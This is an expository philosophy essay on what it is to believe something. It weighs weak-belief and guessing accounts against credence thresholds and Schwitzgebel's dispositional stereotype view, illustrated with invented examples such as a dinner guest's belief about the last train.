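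Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, adds that a sentence can sound fine even when it is literally false. The American politician Thaddeus Stevens supposedly told Abraham Lincoln that Simon Cameron "would not steal a red-hot stove". If Cameron would have stolen even that, the remark was false, but it was still a good way for Stevens to call him a thief. Similarly, "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" might sound fine because it conveys that the speaker has some reason to expect rain, even if she doesn't believe it is raining. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, finds this sort of reply unconvincing. He thinks that "I think" and "I believe" probably work as hedges because it takes so little evidence to think or believe something.

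The hedging explanation works less well for reports about other people. "Nadia believes that it leaves at 23:10, but she isn't sure" also sounds fine, and the host who says it is describing Nadia, not softening his own claim about the train. But his sentence shows only that belief requires less than being sure, which even someone who sets the threshold at 0.95 can accept.

### "I don't believe it will rain"

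Although "I don't believe it will rain" is literally true of a person with no view about the weather, listeners usually take it to mean "I believe it *won't* rain." Linguists call this *neg-raising*. "Want" works the same way, since people who say they don't want to go usually mean that they want not to go. "Is sure" does not, since people who say they aren't sure it will rain don't usually mean that they are sure it won't.

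Hawthorne and colleagues notice that "want", "like", "advise" and "recommend" all allow neg-raising, while "need", "love", "command" and "is certain" do not. Since the verbs in the first group seem to describe weaker states, they infer that "believe", which also allows neg-raising, describes a weaker state too.

Clarke warns against drawing conclusions about the mind from a pattern with so many exceptions. The English verb "hope" allows neg-raising and the German *hoffen* does not, but this is hardly evidence that Germans hope more strongly. "Want" allows it easily and "desire" only with difficulty. The linguist Romoli explains neg-raising without appealing to weakness. He proposes that listeners assume the person has an opinion about whether it will rain, so if she doesn't believe it will, she must believe it won't. Rothschild himself conceded in 2020 that the original argument "clearly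 does not work", though he still finds neg-raising suggestive.

Neg-raising can make a report of "no" misleading, whether or not it shows that belief is weak. Suppose Priya has never looked at a timetable and has no opinion about when the last train leaves. If the host tells the others that Priya doesn't believe it leaves at 23:10, they will probably think she disagrees with Nadia.

### Comparing "believes" with other words

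"Tim thinks it's raining, but he doesn't believe that it is" sounds contradictory. Hawthorne and colleagues take this as evidence that believing requires no more than thinking. They also find it odd to say that Tim suspects John stole the painting but doesn't think he did, although they are less confident about this example.

Clarke objects to the choice of topics. Nobody expects Tim to have firm opinions about an unsolved theft or tomorrow's weather, so "thinks" and "suspects" may seem equivalent only because no stronger attitude would be reasonable. Clarke suggests using duller factual questions, such as whether it's legal to turn right at a red light in Michigan.

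Clarke's main argument is that English has many other ways to say that someone believes something. He looked for them by comparing translations of a verse from Paul's letter to the Romans, which different translators begin with "we hold", "we maintain", "we conclude" or "we reckon". He then found modern, non-religious uses of four phrases and put them through the same tests:

| Sentence | How it sounds |
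|---|---|
| Tim thinks it's legal to turn right here, but he isn't *satisfied* that it is. | Fine, so being satisfied takes more than thinking. |
| Tim hasn't *concluded* that it's legal to turn right here. | It doesn't suggest that he has concluded it's illegal. |
| Tim *has concluded* that he can turn right here, but he isn't certain. | Fine, so concluding takes less than certainty. |

"Holds" and "maintains" give the same results. So even if "believes" is weak, English speakers can describe a stronger state that still falls short of certainty.

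One could object that these phrases add something to belief. A person who has *concluded* something has usually reasoned about it, and a person who *maintains* something has usually said it. Clarke answers that strong belief may well be a complex state, such as an opinion someone has reached by weighing the evidence decisively. That seems a fair defence of his modest claim that the stronger state is ordinary, but it doesn't help a host who has used the plain word "believes" work out what he has said.

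### Best guesses

One piece of evidence for weak belief is a horse-race example that Hawthorne and colleagues credit to Jeremy Goodman. Horse A has a 0.45 chance of winning, B has 0.28 and C has 0.27. Someone who knows these chances can say "I think A will win", or even "I believe A will win", although she knows A is more likely to lose than to win. If what she says is true, belief doesn't require a credence above one-half.

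Holguín argues that no lower threshold would work either. Suppose A holds ten tickets in a 1,000-ticket lottery and 990 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, you can answer "A", though A's chance is only 0.01. You can also say there's nobody you think will win. Holguín considers both answers rational. So a host who knew all Nadia's credences might still not know what she thinks.

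A second pair of races creates a deeper problem for thresholds. One bettor gives horses A, B and C chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Another gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first may think that A will win, while the second should think that B will, or have no view. But the second bettor is more confident of A than the first is. If belief only required enough confidence, the second bettor would think that A will win whenever the first did.

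Holguín therefore proposes that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, work out what makes one guess better than another. A good guess should be likely to be true, but it should also be informative, which they measure by the share of the possible answers it rules out. "A will win" rules out two horses in three, and "A or B" rules out one in three. A false guess is worth nothing. If *J* is a number, at least 1, that represents how much the guesser cares about being informative, a guess is worth on average

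chance that it is true × *J*^(share of answers ruled out)

Here are the results for Goodman's race with two values of *J*:

| Guess | Chance of being true | Average worth if *J* = 3.375 | Average worth if *J* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 × 2.25 ≈ 1.01 | 0.45 × 4 = 1.80 |
| A or B | 0.73 | 0.73 × 1.5 ≈ 1.10 | 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 |
| A, B or C | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 1 × 1 = 1.00 |

Someone with the higher value of *J* should guess that A will win, and someone with the lower value should guess "A or B". If *J* is below about 2.57, the best guess is that one of the three will win, which rules out none of them. But "A or C" is never the best guess, because it is as informative as "A or B" and less likely to be true.

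On this account, what a person thinks depends on the question. The question "Will A win or not?" has only two answers, and the likelier one is that A won't win. So the same person, without changing her credences, can think that A will win when the question is *which* horse will win, and that A won't when the question is *whether* A will.

This causes trouble for anyone who combines reports. In an example of Holguín's, there's a 40% chance that James Bond is in London and a 20% chance that he is in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. The natural answer is "London, I think" if someone asks which city he is in, and "Germany" if someone asks which country, even though everyone knows that London isn't in Germany. Holguín still holds that people should think whatever follows from the other things they think, but only while the question stays the same. If a reporter says that an agent thinks Bond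 is in London, and bases this on her answer about cities, he can't add that she thinks Bond is in Britain.

### How well the guessing account fits

*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a test by Quillien and his colleagues in which participants looked at a box of twelve balls in up to four colours and guessed which colour someone would draw at random. They could name as many colours as they liked. When there were three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. When one colour had nine balls and the others had one each, most people named only that colour. When the four colours had six, three, two and one balls, about half named one colour and about half named two.

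Dorst and Mandelkern's theory fitted most of the results well, but it failed when the colours had five, three, three and one balls. The theory predicted that most people would name two colours, but they mostly named one or three. Quillien and his colleagues think that a guess of "red or blue" suggests that blue is likelier than any colour left out, which isn't true when blue and yellow are tied. Dorst and Mandelkern had noticed that people avoid guesses that separate nearly equal answers, and suggested that people prefer guesses that clearly beat the alternatives. The guessing account may need this extra preference, but the results mostly support its main idea.

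Quillien's participants were guessing, though, and were not asked what they *believed*. A person who clicks "red" when five balls in twelve are red may deny that she believes the ball will be red. The experiment supports a theory of guesses, but Holguín's step from guesses to beliefs still rests on judgments about how sentences sound.

Clarke doubts that step. In racing and lotteries, he says, people expect nothing better than a guess, so it's unsurprising that "I think" introduces one. He also recalls two podcast hosts discussing what a young baseball player would do in his first major-league at-bat. One gave only the chances of each outcome. The other guessed that the player would walk, although that wasn't the most likely outcome. Clarke can see why someone would think it a mistake to go beyond the chances and guess, and why someone might simply pick an outcome to bet on. But he has trouble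 seeing why a person who may guess at all must guess the most likely outcome.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust people's sense of what is reasonable when the facts are uncertain. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read that Linda had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. When they had to choose, 85% said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that these participants were rating the two answers as guesses, and that the more informative one was the better guess. Clarke takes the continuing dispute over Linda as a sign that it is hard to tell what judgement people are expressing in such cases. If so, the fact that people readily say "I think A will win" is weaker evidence than it looks.

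### Loose talk, or two senses

Sarah Moss took almost the opposite view in 2019. As Holguín describes it, she holds that "Nadia thinks that it leaves at 23:10" strictly implies that Nadia has a credence of 1, but that people often treat a credence near enough to 1 as though it were 1. Much ordinary talk is loose in this way. A host can say that his guests arrived at eight when they arrived at three minutes past, because the difference doesn't matter, though it would if he were describing the start of a race. Moss's view can therefore explain why Nadia's 0.9 might be near enough to 1 over coffee but not before an operation.

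Loose talk can also explain "She believes it, but she isn't sure." People say "They arrived at eight, but not at *exactly* eight" without seeming to contradict themselves. A defender of Moss could say that "sure", like "exactly", makes listeners apply the strict standard.

The horse race is harder for Moss to explain. "Near enough to 1" would have to include 0.45. But the speaker's credence that A will lose is 0.55, which is nearer to 1, so the speaker would count as thinking both that A will win and that A will lose. Moss could avoid this by letting "near enough" mean different things for different claims. Holguín replies that Moss still couldn't explain the two bettors, since the one with the higher credence that A will win is the one who doesn't think A will win.

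Perhaps each side is right about a different use of "believes". The word "open" has two uses that differ in a similar way. On a spaceship, "If the airlock is open, the cabin will lose pressure" is a warning about even the smallest gap, while in "We can't leave until the space door is open", the word means *fully* open. The philosopher Logins thinks that "confident" also has a minimal and a maximal reading, and that "confident" captures the ordinary notion of belief. "Believes" could similarly have a weak reading, on which it reports a best guess, and a stronger one, on which it reports something close to a settled view.

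Some puzzling reactions would make sense if the everyday notion of belief had both a weak and a strong reading, though Hawthorne and colleagues insist that the notion is "unambiguously a weak one". Suppose your only evidence about the stolen phone is the statistic about men. If someone asks who you think took it, you might well answer "Jake, I suppose." If they ask whether you believe that Jake is a thief, you might say no. The guessing account seems right about the first question, and Buchak's view that you don't believe Jake did it seems right about the second.

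But anyone who appeals to two readings has to say which one a speaker intends. Otherwise they could assign any awkward example to the other reading. The question the speaker is answering often helps, because a guess can answer "Which horse?" but not "Have you made up your mind?" A bare "She believes it" gives the listener much less to go on.

### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Because philosophers can disagree for decades about what ordinary speakers would say, some have asked ordinary speakers directly. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) revived a case from Colin Radford in which Kate correctly writes in an exam that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603, but feels that she is guessing. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think that Kate may know the date but not believe, or at least not clearly believe, that Elizabeth died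 then.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put this case and four similar ones to survey participants. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) summarises their result as showing that a "non-trivial percentage" of people think there can be knowledge without belief, and adds four more studies. It concludes that philosophers shouldn't assume without argument that knowledge requires belief. *What believing usually is* recounts a similar experiment about Tim, whose wife is cheating on him. Participants asked whether he "knows" about it said yes more often than those asked whether he "believes" it. The paper proposes that this is because "knows" describes the information a person has, whereas "believes" describes what he sincerely endorses as true.

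Kate's case was designed for another purpose, but it makes difficulties for the weak-belief view. If believing something is having it as your best guess, Kate seems to believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. People who say that she knows the date but doesn't believe it must mean more by "believes" than having a best guess. A defender of the view could reply that the exam forced Kate to write something. Dorst and Mandelkern distinguish the act of guessing from the state of having a guess in mind, since a person under threat will name an exact number of jellybeans in a jar without having any real view. But Kate's answer wasn't random, because she had learned the date and that learning still guided what she wrote.

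Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend the traditional view that knowledge requires belief. They say that Kate does have a *dispositional* belief, which a person can have without thinking of it, as most people believe that Paris is in France even while they are asleep. When Rose and Schaffer worded the question to pick out this kind of belief, participants' answers fitted the traditional view. This suggests that people answer a different question when "believes" is left unexplained than when the kind of belief is specified, so the experiments don't show that people are confused about Kate.

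In *Knowing that P without believing that P*, an online discussion of the original paper, the paper's defenders cite Gilbert Ryle's remark that "know" is a "capacity verb" and "believe" a "tendency verb". Knowing the date means being able to get it right, while believing it means tending to act and speak accordingly. Kate's hesitation suggests that she lacks some of these tendencies. On this view, the survey participants were not measuring her confidence when they did not say that she "believes" the date.

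Some researchers also question whether "believes" means the same as "thinks", an assumption the argument for weak belief usually relies on. Holguín supports the assumption by pointing out that it sounds odd to say, "My friends think I'm a good person, but my mom believes I am." Clarke's counterexample is a detective who says, "I think he's dead, but I won't believe it until I see the body." Clarke also cites Heiphetz and colleagues, who used a large collection of texts and some experiments to argue in 2021 that the two words are not synonyms, and related work by Van Leeuwen and colleagues. That would fit the studies in which participants preferred "believes" for John's religious views and "thinks" for his factual ones.

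"Think" is also much more common than "believe". It is the twelfth most common verb in English, while "believe" is the fiftieth, and in speech people use "think" more than six times as often. Listeners who hear the rarer word may assume the speaker had a reason to choose it. If so, evidence about what people *think* at a horse race may not show much about what they believe.

### From the word to the state

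Even if Hawthorne and colleagues are right about the word "believes", people may still have a stronger state of mind. Clarke points out that they infer what ordinary speech can describe from what "believes" refers to, and then draw a conclusion about the ordinary concept of belief. His four phrases block the first inference. The second also needs a defence, because people may have a concept without having a single word for it.

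Philosophers can also stop claiming to describe the ordinary concept. Greco, who identifies belief with a credence of 1, says that nobody should take his view seriously as an account of how English speakers use "believe". He is interested in a state more closely related to knowledge. Examples about horse races therefore can't refute his view, but Nadia's host can't use it to decide when to use the word either. Usage also can't settle whether Nadia has the default disposition that Ross and Schroeder describe, to treat 23:10 as true when she makes plans, because having that disposition doesn't depend on what English speakers call it.

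The host can learn from ordinary usage how listeners will understand him. Goodman and Holguín (2022) say in *Thinking and being sure* that what we think and what we are sure of both matter to how we should act, but in quite different ways. In their sense, people can be sure of something even if their minds could be changed, and they are commonly sure of things like their own names and where they were born. If the babysitter asks when Nadia thinks the last train leaves, "23:10" is a true answer, and would be even if Nadia were only half sure. If the babysitter asks whether Nadia is sure, the host should probably say no, since another guest's remark was enough to make Nadia doubt it. The babysitter might still not know when to expect Nadia, because Nadia can sincerely say "23:10" all evening and still leave to catch the 22:50.

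## Setting a threshold on dispositions

If belief is high enough confidence, Nadia's getting up early to catch the 22:50 is at most a clue to how sure she is that the last train leaves at 23:10. On a dispositional account, her host could instead count it directly in deciding whether she believes this. He would ask how closely her actions, feelings and conclusions match what people expect of someone who believes it, and report that she does if the match is close enough. Eric Schwitzgebel has defended an account of this kind since 2001, though he does not set a numerical threshold.

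### The dispositional stereotype

Schwitzgebel uses "stereotype" to mean a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. The stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs. A white tiger with three legs is still a tiger, but not a stereotypical one. Some stereotypes consist of dispositions. For example, people expect someone hot-tempered to respond angrily to small provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight. Schwitzgebel thinks that being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this *dispositional stereotype*, and that believing something is much the same.

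He sorts the dispositions that go with a belief into three kinds. If someone believes that there is beer in the fridge, her readiness to offer a guest a beer is *behavioural*. Her tendencies to feel surprise at an empty fridge and to say silently "there's beer in my fridge" are *phenomenal*, because they are tendencies to have conscious experiences. Her readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house is *cognitive*, because it leads to a mental state that isn't just an experience.

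Schwitzgebel's account includes dispositions to have experiences, which helps with a standard objection to older dispositional theories, most of which concentrated on behaviour. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures who have beliefs about the weather but can't act on them. If belief were only a tendency to behave in certain ways, the weather watchers would have no beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's account they can have them, because they could still be surprised by rain. He also allows the description of a belief to mention other states of mind. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there for one only if they want one, and he leaves "want" in the description.

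Nobody could write out the whole stereotype for a belief. But people know roughly what to expect of someone who holds a belief, even one they have never come across, such as the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard. Their expectations may differ somewhat, but Schwitzgebel thinks they agree well enough about the central ones, as they do about what a typical chair is like.

On this account, to believe a claim is to "match to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects" the stereotype for believing it. Schwitzgebel says what counts as appropriate depends on context. Suppose a child learns for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we shouldn't say so if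 we want to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best description of it differs.

### Excuses

Joe doesn't tell his guests about the beer in his fridge, but he is excused because he is stingy. He would be equally excused if he had blacked out or if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel holds that a fully excused failure doesn't count against the belief at all. But if Joe denies having beer when he isn't lying, under threat or confused about the question, he has probably forgotten about it.

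Ignorance is a weaker excuse. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't know that Budweiser is a beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

Schwitzgebel considers a general rule that excuses a failure confined to a narrow range of circumstances. The rule excuses Joe's silence, which lasts only while he has guests. But Schwitzgebel decides that the rule adds little to saying "other things being equal", and that we still have to judge how widely the pattern would break down and how much that matters. Excuses must have some limit, since otherwise we could defend any belief report by excusing every failure. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* suggests that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation less useful.

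It can also be hard to tell whether a person lacks a disposition or has one that is blocked. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, gives the example of someone who keeps quiet about a friend's surprise party. She is still disposed to say what she believes when asked, but she holds back to keep the secret. In other cases there is no clear difference between a blocked disposition and a missing one, and Tumulty thinks it is then indeterminate whether the person has the belief.

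### Juliet

In Schwitzgebel's best-known example, Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and is convinced that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and often. Yet when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised by a clever comment from a black student than from other students, although black students make them just as often. Her bias also affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

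Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes all races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't, so hers is an *in-between case*. He compares her to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He could call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, we could say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent if we only want to know which side she would take in a debate, but a black student advising another about taking her class could fairly say that she doesn't.

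Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler give a plainer answer in cases like this. They connect belief with our thoughtful responses, which are sensitive to evidence. Gendler uses the word "alief" for the state behind our automatic responses, so Juliet would have egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that automatic responses are often sensitive to evidence too. For example, someone who starts parking in a new place may soon walk there without thinking. And Juliet's politics may strongly influence her considered opinion, which might be slow to change if the evidence changed.

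David Hunter thinks people can have beliefs that they themselves judge to be false, which would allow us to say that Juliet believes the races are unequal. Schwitzgebel finds this somewhat appealing, because her students have to deal with her everyday behaviour, not her arguments. But he objects that it leaves out what she concludes when she thinks about the evidence, which is also part of what we want to know when we ask what someone believes.

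Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for his view. If a sincere judgement were enough for belief, people could too easily assure themselves that they were free of racist beliefs. This is a reason to *adopt* a demanding notion of belief, but it doesn't show that people already have one. Schwitzgebel would not object to that, since he thinks there are only better and worse ways of conceptualising the world, given our values and the facts. But it should matter to Nadia's host, because his listeners will understand "believes" as they already do.

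### What a threshold would need

To set a threshold on degree of match, someone would have to decide:

- which dispositions count
- how much weight each one gets
- how reliably a person must show each one
- over what range of situations
- who sets the cut-off, and for what purpose.

The first four decisions would make it possible to calculate a score. For each disposition, let *w* be its weight and *r* the share of relevant occasions on which the person shows it, from 0 to 1. Then

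degree of match = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Before we count how many of a belief's dispositions someone has, we have to leave out any whose absence is excused. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, takes nine dispositions from Gilbert Ryle's description of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, and imagines a man who has only five of them. He tells himself that the ice is thin, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders and pictures disasters. But he doesn't tell other people, agree with those who say it is thin, contradict those who deny it, or warn anyone. Yet he may be quite sure that the ice is thin and be hoping to see someone fall through. On Schwitzgebel's account, his malice excuses all four failures, so he has five out of five of the dispositions that count.

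Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure a proportion of dispositions if there is no definite number of them. This is a serious problem for a score, because "Says '23:10' when asked" could count as one disposition or as a separate one for each person who might ask. Splitting it up would raise Nadia's score without changing anything about her. A scorer could fix the list in advance, but the score would then mean little to anyone who hadn't seen the list.

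The range of situations matters just as much. Schwitzgebel once described having a full belief about a college neighbour's name, which he later half forgot. Rowbottom points out that even in college Schwitzgebel might have failed to remember the name while blind drunk, so if every possible situation counts, nobody fully believes anything. Drunkenness is easy to exclude, but other situations are harder to decide on. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes a disagreement among developmental psychologists about when children come to know certain things, such as that objects still exist when nobody perceives them. Some reject the easy tests and others reject the hard ones. If knowledge of this sort builds up gradually, equally good tests could give very different ages.

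Tumulty sets a strict standard for when a belief report is "flatly true", but she allows people to make reports that fall short of it for convenience, as long as their listeners won't expect dispositions that the person described lacks. She also thinks that some reports help to make themselves true. If the host tells Nadia, "You believe it's 23:10, so stay for coffee," Nadia may try to act like someone who believes it. That would be a problem for someone who only wanted to measure her dispositions, because the report could change them.

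### Two people who score six

Suppose two of the host's other guests, Ruth and Sam, also take the late train. Ruth has read the new timetable but still has habits from the years when the last train left at 22:50. Sam has caught the 23:10 for months without thinking about it, and recites the old time when anyone asks. Here are ten dispositions that go with believing that the last train leaves at 23:10 (the list and the results are invented):

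| Disposition | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Says "23:10" when asked | Yes | No |
| 2. Corrects a guest who says "22:50" | Yes | No |
| 3. Thinks "23:10" when the timetable comes to mind | Yes | No |
| 4. Picks 23:10 from a list of times | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Concludes that someone leaving at 22:55 could catch it | Yes | No |
| 6. Puts on a coat in time for 23:10 and no earlier | No | Yes |
| 7. Feels calm at the table at 22:45 | No | Yes |
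| 8. Gives the babysitter an hour that fits 23:10 | No | Yes |
| 9. Accepts coffee at 22:40 | No | Yes |
| 10. Would be surprised to find the station locked at 23:00 | Yes | Yes |

Ruth and Sam both score six out of ten, but a guest should ask Ruth for the time of the train and follow Sam to catch it without leaving too early. The score therefore doesn't predict what someone will say or when they will leave.

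Weights don't solve this problem. If the first five dispositions count double, because the host cares most about what people say and think, then Ruth scores

(5 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.73

and Sam scores

(1 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.47

If the last five count double, the two scores swap. With a cut-off of 0.7, Ruth counts as believing in the 23:10 train under the first weighting, and Sam does under the second. A host who knows which weights to use must already know what his listener wants to find out, so he could answer that question directly.

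The score is still useful at the extremes, because someone who scores ten out of ten will do so however the host weights the list. Schwitzgebel says belief reports are useful because people who have some of the dispositions tend to have most of the others. Ruth and Sam are exceptions, and for them he would list the dispositions and look for a familiar pattern. Sam fits one such pattern, which Schwitzgebel illustrates with a driver who knows exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but couldn't put it into words.

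### Vagueness

Many philosophers would say that "believes" has borderline cases because it is vague. This is what Keefe said in defence of a threshold on credence. But there are several theories of vagueness, and they have different implications for Ruth:

| Theory | Is "Ruth believes that it leaves at 23:10" true? |
|---|---|
| There is a sharp line that nobody can find | It is true or false, but nobody can know which. |
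| There is no fact of the matter | It is neither true nor false. |
| Truth comes in degrees | It is partly true, perhaps to degree 0.6. |
| Context sets the line | It may be true in one conversation and false in another. |

On the first theory, some exact combination of dispositions is just enough for belief, and Ruth either has enough or doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything about people like her and still be unable to classify them, because there is nothing further to find out. Someone who believed in a hidden line would agree that we couldn't classify her, but would say this was because we couldn't tell where the line was.

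On one version of the second theory, a report of belief is true if it is true on every reasonable way to draw the line, and false if it is false on every one. Ruth passes on one weighting and fails on the other, so if both are reasonable, it is neither true nor false that she believes it. "Either she believes it or she doesn't" is still true, because it is true on each weighting.

Degrees of truth based on a score have the same faults as the score. The reports about Ruth and Sam would both be 0.6 true, even though the two behave very differently. The number is also easy to mistake for a credence, but Ruth may have no doubt about the time when she states it.

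The fourth theory fits what Schwitzgebel says about Juliet, whose students and debating opponents need different answers. But he adds that a careful, general description should not give a simple answer, which is closer to the second theory. In these cases, he prefers to drop the rule that every statement is either true or false. For readers who want to keep the rule, he suggests saying that it is false that Juliet believes in equality, false that she believes in inequality, and true that she "in-between believes" each. He admits that vagueness remains, because there will be unclear cases between believing and in-between believing.

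### Could it be confidence after all?

Some people don't fully match the stereotype for a belief because they are only fairly confident. If Joe has a credence of about 0.75 that there is beer in the fridge, he may say "let me check" instead of offering someone a beer, and he will be less surprised to find none than someone who was sure. Schwitzgebel counts this as one kind of in-between case.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think middling confidence explains every in-between case of belief. His example is Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, but when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his denials. Schwitzgebel says she is quite confident in some situations that Adam smokes and quite confident in others that he doesn't, whereas a credence of 0.6 would make her sound like someone wondering about the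 result of an election.

Rowbottom agrees that one middling number can't describe such cases, but he thinks credences can still explain them. In-between believing might just be having a credence that is very sensitive to context. Perhaps Geraldine's credence is 0.1 at lunch and 0.9 at two in the morning. People can also have different credences in the same claim given different background information. If Geraldine's mood has changed but her information hasn't, her credence is unstable and probably irrational, but it is still a credence.

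Schwitzgebel replies that this gives no account of a person's overall attitude, such as what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Rowbottom could answer that she has a standing set of credences, one for each situation she might be in. But a full list of these would already be much like a dispositional profile. Schwitzgebel's other reply is harder to answer. Juliet can undervalue a black student's essay on equality at the same moment as she judges its conclusion to be true. A high credence at that moment wouldn't explain the grade, and a low one wouldn't explain her judgement.

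### Stored representations

Representationalism, the main rival to Schwitzgebel's account, holds that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind and available for reasoning. A person who wants a beer retrieves the representation and walks to the kitchen. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* presents this as naturally a yes-or-no view, because it is hard to see what it would mean for a representation to be "half-stored".

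Representationalists have two main replies. The first is that a representation can be fully stored but hard to reach. If someone can pick an old acquaintance's name from a list but not recall it unaided, the name is still stored. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, borrow this distinction between failures of storage and failures of access from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. The second reply is that a representation can be partly a belief. Representationalists usually think that a representation must play a certain role in the mind to be a belief, and it may play only part of that role. Schwitzgebel himself grants that they can allow such in-between cases.

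The second reply is that stored representations explain what dispositions only describe. Schwitzgebel reports that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use them to explain how beliefs cause behaviour and why we can generally believe whatever we can say. Representationalists can also appeal to an old finding by Jerome Bruner and his colleagues about sorting playing cards. People were faster and made fewer mistakes when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards, so the difference seems to come from how people represent the task. Someone who appeals only to dispositions can say that one group was disposed to sort faster, but not explain why.

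Schwitzgebel agrees that deep explanations are good when we have them, but he doubts that we have one here. He compares representationalists to someone who insists that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E", since otherwise nothing would explain extraverted behaviour. Something inside people does explain that behaviour, but it needn't be a switch, and we don't define extraversion by it. In the same way, a representation might be present whenever someone believes something and still not be what belief is.

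In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose inner workings are completely unknown. One of them has all the dispositions that go with believing that there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel thinks this is enough for it to have the belief, whatever is going on inside it. He argues that if representationalists say that anything with the right dispositions has the right representation, their view differs from his only in wording. If they instead make definite claims about how minds store information, they may turn out to be wrong about the aliens, and about us.

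The definite claims also raise awkward questions. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, asks which of many nearly redundant representations a person has stored, and which of them causes a given action. A woman who walks to the kitchen might have stored "there's beer in the fridge", "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", or both. If she has stored only one, she can quickly work out the other, and it isn't obvious which one caused her to go.

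Some of this dispute is about facts that nobody knows yet. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel said he would abandon his view if scientists could one day point to the exact structure a person has if she believes her daughter is at school. The card-sorting result falls far short of that. It is good evidence that people represent their tasks in some form, but not that "she believes it" is a report about such representations. Even a representationalist host has to judge Nadia by what she says and does.

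### Beliefs with no stereotype

Moore and Botterill raise a problem that would remain even if nobody ever found a stored representation. What people do because of a belief depends on everything else they think and want. Socrates drank from his cup even though he believed it held enough hemlock to kill him. One person who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep, while another gets up to catch a train. Moore and Botterill accept that some beliefs, like the one about the beer, come with typical behaviour, but only, they think, because many people share the same tastes and customs. Most beliefs, they argue, have no stereotype. Perhaps all we should expect of someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena is that she will say so if she wants to be informative, which they call a "lamentably thin" stereotype.

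They conclude that beliefs are information, which people use differently depending on their other states of mind. Defining a belief by its typical effects would be like defining the distance between two places by how long the trip takes, and treating people who limp as exceptions.

Schwitzgebel had already discussed a similar objection, made by Roderick Chisholm in 1957. In the example, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the station in twenty-five minutes, but he is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up. Schwitzgebel accepts the point but says that it refutes only those who want to replace all talk of the mind with talk of behaviour. His own stereotypes can include conditions that mention desires, such as "if he wants to pick her up".

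This is enough for Geronimo, but it doesn't fully answer Moore and Botterill. We can say what someone who believes it is 6.30 will do once we know what she wants, but we work this out by asking what would make sense if it *were* 6.30. The content of the belief therefore seems to come before the list of dispositions. This matters less to a reporter than to someone who wants to know what belief is. The host can use what he knows about trains to decide what to expect from Nadia, and then check whether she does it.

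A threshold is harder to apply to the Napoleon example. If a belief has only one or two typical effects, a score for degree of match is little more than a record of what the person says. In the comments on *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel contrasts believing "I'm a loser" with having a stored piece of information, such as that Sacramento is the capital of California. He says his account "works great" for vague beliefs of the first sort, which resemble personality traits, and that he originally designed it for them. Juliet's belief about race is also of this sort. Nadia's belief about the train is in between, since it affects when she puts on her coat but not how she lives.

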